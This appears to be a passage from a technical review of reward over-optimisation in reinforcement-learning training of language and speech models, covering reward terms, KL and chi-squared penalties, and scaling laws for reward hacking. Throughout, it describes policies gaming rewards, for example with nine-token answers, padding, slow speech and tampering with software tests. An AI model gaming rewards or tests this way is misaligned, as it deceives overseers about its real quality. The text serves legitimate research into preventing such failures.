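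Adding other terms to the reward also helped. Listeners' ratings rose with each term that Zhong and colleagues added, including the length window and the reward for natural pauses. In the role-play experiment, combining the style and recognition rewards produced better-rated speech than either alone. Liu, Dong and colleagues combined rewards for passing tests and for keeping correct answers short with an added reward for code that runs without crashing. With GRPO, the share of programs with crash-causing bugs on one set of problems fell from 14.1% to 3.9%, while the test pass rate rose from 63.2% to 65.6%.

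One difference between the added rewards is how easily a policy can earn them while neglecting the rest of the task. Any nine-token guess earns a brevity reward, but it is harder to match natural pauses without reading the sentence properly. The role-play reward also gave nothing to readings with many recognition errors, so good style could not make up for garbled words. Similarly, when Li, Woo and colleagues rewarded fast programs, the share of problems solved fell from 59.3% to 35.0% when speed and correctness were added with equal weight, but was 59.5% when speed was rewarded only in correct programs.

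The reward for code that does not crash is a partial exception. It had no gate, and a program that does nothing would earn it, yet the model kept solving problems. The model's main reward gave credit for each test passed, which may have provided a useful signal even on problems it could not fully solve.

These successes may give too favourable a picture, because developers have less reason to publish reward terms that failed, and many reports measure only the qualities that the reward scores. The trial runs that Li, Woo and colleagues used to choose a gate suggest that developers could screen a new term by first training a model on it alone for a few hundred steps, which shows the easiest way to earn it. In those trials, a model trained only on a secondary reward could end up writing nine-token answers, while one trained on correctness still wrote hundreds of tokens.

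## Limiting how far training moves the model

Developers can also leave the reward as it is and limit how far training moves the policy from its starting point, usually with a KL penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given input, let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces output y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and r(y) the reward. Training with the penalty maximises:

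objective = average reward − β × KL

KL = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The sum runs over all possible outputs and is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. *Direct Preference Optimization* explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

The policy that maximises this objective is:

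π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

Putting this expression into the objective cancels the reference probabilities:

objective = β × log Z − β × Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL distance from π to π*. This distance is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no other policy can do better than π*.

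Calculating Z for a real model would mean scoring every possible output. DPO avoids this by taking the difference between the rewards of two outputs for the same input, which removes the term that contains Z.

Suppose a TTS model reads a sentence at a normal pace 90% of the time, with a reward of 0.93, and slowly the other 10%, with a reward of 0.98. The formula multiplies the odds of slow speech by exp(0.05 / β).

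| β | Odds multiplied by | Slow speech (%) | Average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 10 | 0.935 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 3.5 | 28 | 0.944 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 148 | 94 | 0.977 | 1.96 |

Slow speech becomes more common at every setting, because the penalty limits how much the policy exploits the reward but does not correct the reward itself. The penalty also limits wanted changes. If the rarer reading were the one that pronounced a surname correctly, the model would still mispronounce the name 72% of the time at a β of 0.04.

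The penalty also protects better against some exploits than others. At a β of 0.04, a type of output that starts at 10% of all outputs needs a reward lead of 0.09 to reach half of them, while one that starts at one in ten thousand needs a lead of 0.37. A strange noise that the reference model almost never makes is therefore harder to reinforce than slow reading, which it already produces sometimes.

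These figures are for β applied to the raw reward, but GRPO first divides rewards by their standard deviation. When a group contains only two reward values, this puts them at least two units apart, however close they were. A β of 0.04 would then let the model end up speaking slowly almost every time if training continued for long enough. But training usually stops much earlier, and the same β prevented most of the lengthening in the Japanese experiment with the kana reward. A β that works in one system may therefore be far too weak or too strong in another.

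### Quality that rises and then falls

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement of the effects of different penalty strengths. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. To test how far they could trust the reward model, they trained policies against an early version of it with a range of KL penalties and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

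People liked the summaries more after light optimisation, but their preference fell with further optimisation, while the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's choices. Summaries from a policy at a KL distance of 250 were long, poor and full of quirks, although they still conveyed the gist of the post.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries changed. It matched human judgments in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a model trained only by imitation, but in about 50%, no better than chance, for those from a model trained on human feedback.

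Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in more detail. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

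Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the original policy. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy: a describes the early gains, and b describes how strongly the proxy misleads the policy as the policy moves away from its starting point. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.3 for b, the gold score under reinforcement learning reaches 2.6 at a distance of 5, peaks at 3.1 at a distance of about 10, and is back at its starting level by 28. In general, the formulas predict that all the gains will be gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak for reinforcement learning, and at twice that distance for best-of-n.

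Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

KL distance is not a universal measure of optimisation. Picking the best of 1,000 responses moves the policy by a KL distance of only about 5.9, whereas reinforcement learning had to move it much further for a similar gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that changes unrelated to the reward can also increase the KL distance, and that a small, well-aimed change could alter the policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little to it.

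### The penalty as a way of stopping early

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, measured by KL distance. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance but did not raise the gold score at a given distance. The researchers compare the effect to early stopping, which means ending training before quality declines.

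At the same KL distance, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the proxy overstated their quality more. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent versions. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

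If the penalty acts like early stopping, developers still have to find the point where true quality peaks. As with the proxy points of Moskovitz and colleagues, this requires some measure of true quality, such as periodic listening tests. With such a measure, developers could also train without a penalty and choose which checkpoint to keep.

### What later work has revised

Rafailov and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that DPO and related methods over-optimise too. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the rise and fall in win rates well. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the results support the general shape more than the formula's logarithmic term. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop the over-optimisation,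 and may have made it worse.

Developers can also update the reward model during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated that splitting training into k stages and collecting new human feedback for each should raise the final gold score by b × d × log k, assuming that a and b stay constant across stages and that the distances add up. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a method that retrains the reward model as the policy changes. Tuning β improved PPO's gold score, but the retraining method reached a higher gold score and a better balance between score and KL distance. This is consistent with the penalty only limiting the use of an inaccurate reward, while retraining makes the reward more accurate on the policy's current outputs.

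The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If people have made M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL distance of K, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The gain is limited both by how much information the comparisons contain about which responses are good and by how far the policy can move within the KL budget to use that information. The budget should therefore grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles that logarithm, which justifies twice the KL distance but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

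To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and plain log M explained 99.0%, so this experiment hardly distinguishes the two. With noise-free labels, the square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. The researchers selected or reweighted responses written by a fixed model. They did not train a policy, and the rule may need adjusting for reinforcement learning, which uses much more KL for the same gain.

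### Errors with heavy tails

In some circumstances, even a very small KL distance allows unlimited exploitation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true value of an output plus an error. Unlimited exploitation can happen when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x in the reference model's outputs shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

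"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy rewards of the reference model's outputs are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence from the reference model below any chosen limit. Such a policy behaves like the reference model nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high reward. If the true value of the outputs is not heavy-tailed, its average hardly changes, so the proxy score can rise greatly while the outputs are, on average, hardly better than before training.

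An invented example shows why the penalty fails. Suppose training changes a policy so that 1% of its outputs have rewards above 1,000, or 0.001% have rewards above a million. Either change raises the average reward by at least 10. The table gives the KL distance each change requires when the reference model's chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is exp(−x) (not heavy-tailed).

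| Reward threshold | Share of outputs above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, aiming for more extreme rewards achieves the same gain with about 1/500 of the divergence from the original model. With the exponential tail, the required divergence stays at about 10, even when training targets rarer outputs.

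Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. The result can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the proxy is correct on average for outputs of every quality, but its errors are large for mediocre outputs and zero for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for extremely high scores then yields mediocre outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores.

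Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails. When Starling 7B scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, its scores were close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens that would get unusually high scores. The best string they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL distance of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it cannot rule out strings that would raise the average reward more for the same KL distance.

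Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause a decline, so they do not explain the falling curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Kwa and colleagues suggest that in real reward models the errors depend on quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make outputs worse. Padding in an answer and clicks in a voice both fit this description.

A bounded reward rules out the extreme case. Neither 1 minus the CER nor a checker's score of 0 or 1 can exceed 1, so most of the speech and reasoning policies described so far could not have failed in this way. They failed because outputs that scored somewhat higher than they deserved were common and easy to find. Bounding a reward can also distort it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss if its reward were the same for all large losses.

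### A distance that penalises rare outputs more

The problem with heavy tails arises because KL charges little for making a very rare output slightly less rare. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan recommend the chi-squared divergence instead:

χ² = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model, while χ² divergence depends on the ratio itself. The difference is largest for outputs that the reference model almost never produces.

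| Change from the reference model | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Slow speech rises from 10% to 28% of outputs | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| A one-in-a-million noise rises to 1% of outputs | 0.08 | 100 |

The strange noise is a smaller change than slow speech when measured by KL, but nearly 300 times as large when measured by χ². A χ² penalty would do little to limit slow speech, which the reference model already produces fairly often.

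The choice of χ² comes from a guarantee. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ across the reference model's outputs. Measuring each reward in units of its standard deviation there, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

If ρ is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation at a χ² of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. At a χ² of 4, the same proxy gain no longer guarantees an improvement, and the true reward could have fallen by as much as 0.25 standard deviations. To keep the lower bound on the true reward high, training should subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, with a smaller multiple when the correlation is stronger. Developers rarely know ρ exactly, since measuring it requires the true reward for a sample of outputs.

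The researchers tested the idea on a chat model, using a larger reward model's scores as the "true" reward. For each method, the table shows the median and standard deviation of five runs at the best penalty strength.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Adding a penalty mattered much more than the choice of penalty. Training without one lost about seven points, while the two penalised versions differed by 0.13, less than the spread between the KL runs. The χ² runs were more consistent than the KL runs, and χ² also worked over a wider range of penalty strengths, which matters to developers who cannot tune against the true reward. The researchers did not train a policy directly on the larger reward model, because they had found that a policy could exploit it too.

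They also propose measuring distance over the situations a policy reaches, as well as the actions it takes. The two measures are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply. In a simulation of insulin dosing, however, slightly smaller doses at each step eventually took patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on actions did no better than the original policy, with a true reward of −73.4 against −72.6, while a χ² penalty on situations and actions together reached −47.6. Small departures could also add up in language models that carry out long tasks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bases another training method on the same definition of a correlated proxy.

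### Training speech with and without an anchor

A speech experiment shows that restraint can also help a policy earn more reward. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *GROW*, trained a TTS model that generates continuous acoustic features rather than discrete tokens. The model starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts the direction in which to move it to turn it into speech. For each sentence, the policy produced eight readings, and the researchers scored them for low WER and for similarity to the speaker in a clip. Training made the model's predictions fit the better readings more closely and the worse ones less closely:

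loss = Σ advantage × (prediction error)² + β × Σ (difference from the original model's prediction)²

The second term anchors the policy to the original model by limiting the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far the generated features have moved rather than how their probabilities have changed. The table shows the effect of different anchor weights at the same learning rate, averaged over three test sets. Before this training, the average WER was 2.016% and the average similarity 0.676.

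| Anchor weight (β) | Reduction in WER (percentage points) | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.134 | −0.003 |
| 0.025 | 0.458 | +0.039 |
| 0.05 | 0.344 | +0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | +0.020 |
| 1 | 0.068 | +0.004 |

Without the anchor, WER improved only modestly and similarity not at all, even though training rewarded both. With the strongest anchor, the model barely changed. The loss formula explains the poor result without the anchor better than gaming does, since a policy that exploited the reward should have scored well on it. A poor reading has a negative advantage, so the model can lower its loss by increasing its prediction error on that reading. The first term does not limit how large this error can become, but the anchor stops it from growing unchecked.

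The experiment is therefore evidence that an anchor can stabilise training, but it provides little evidence about whether the anchor protects qualities that the reward omits. Yang and colleagues evaluated the speech with the same recognisers and speaker model that supplied the reward. A separate automatic estimate of naturalness stayed about the same in the main run, but they compared anchor weights only on WER and similarity.

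Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* leaves it out on the grounds that learning to reason at length moves a model far from its starting point, so limiting that distance is unnecessary. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO, argue that the penalty exists to keep a policy where a learned reward model is accurate, and that the accuracy of a fixed rule for checking answers doesn't depend on how far the policy moves. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

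The formula for the best policy suggests that the penalty need not reduce accuracy much. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy with a β of 0.1 solves it 99.6% of the time. Real training may never reach that policy, and the penalty can slow progress towards it. The best policy also keeps the relative probabilities of the correct solutions as they were in the reference model, so a solution that was rare because it was unreadable stays rare. Without the penalty, all policies that always answer correctly score equally well, whether or not their solutions are readable.

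The argument about fixed rules is strongest for exact matching against a known answer and weaker for software tests, which a policy may learn to tamper with. It does not apply when a language model judges the answers, or to most speech training, where trained networks supply the reward. Making those networks harder to exploit, as Wang and colleagues tried to do with their emotion classifier, reduces their errors, while a KL penalty can only keep the policy away from them.
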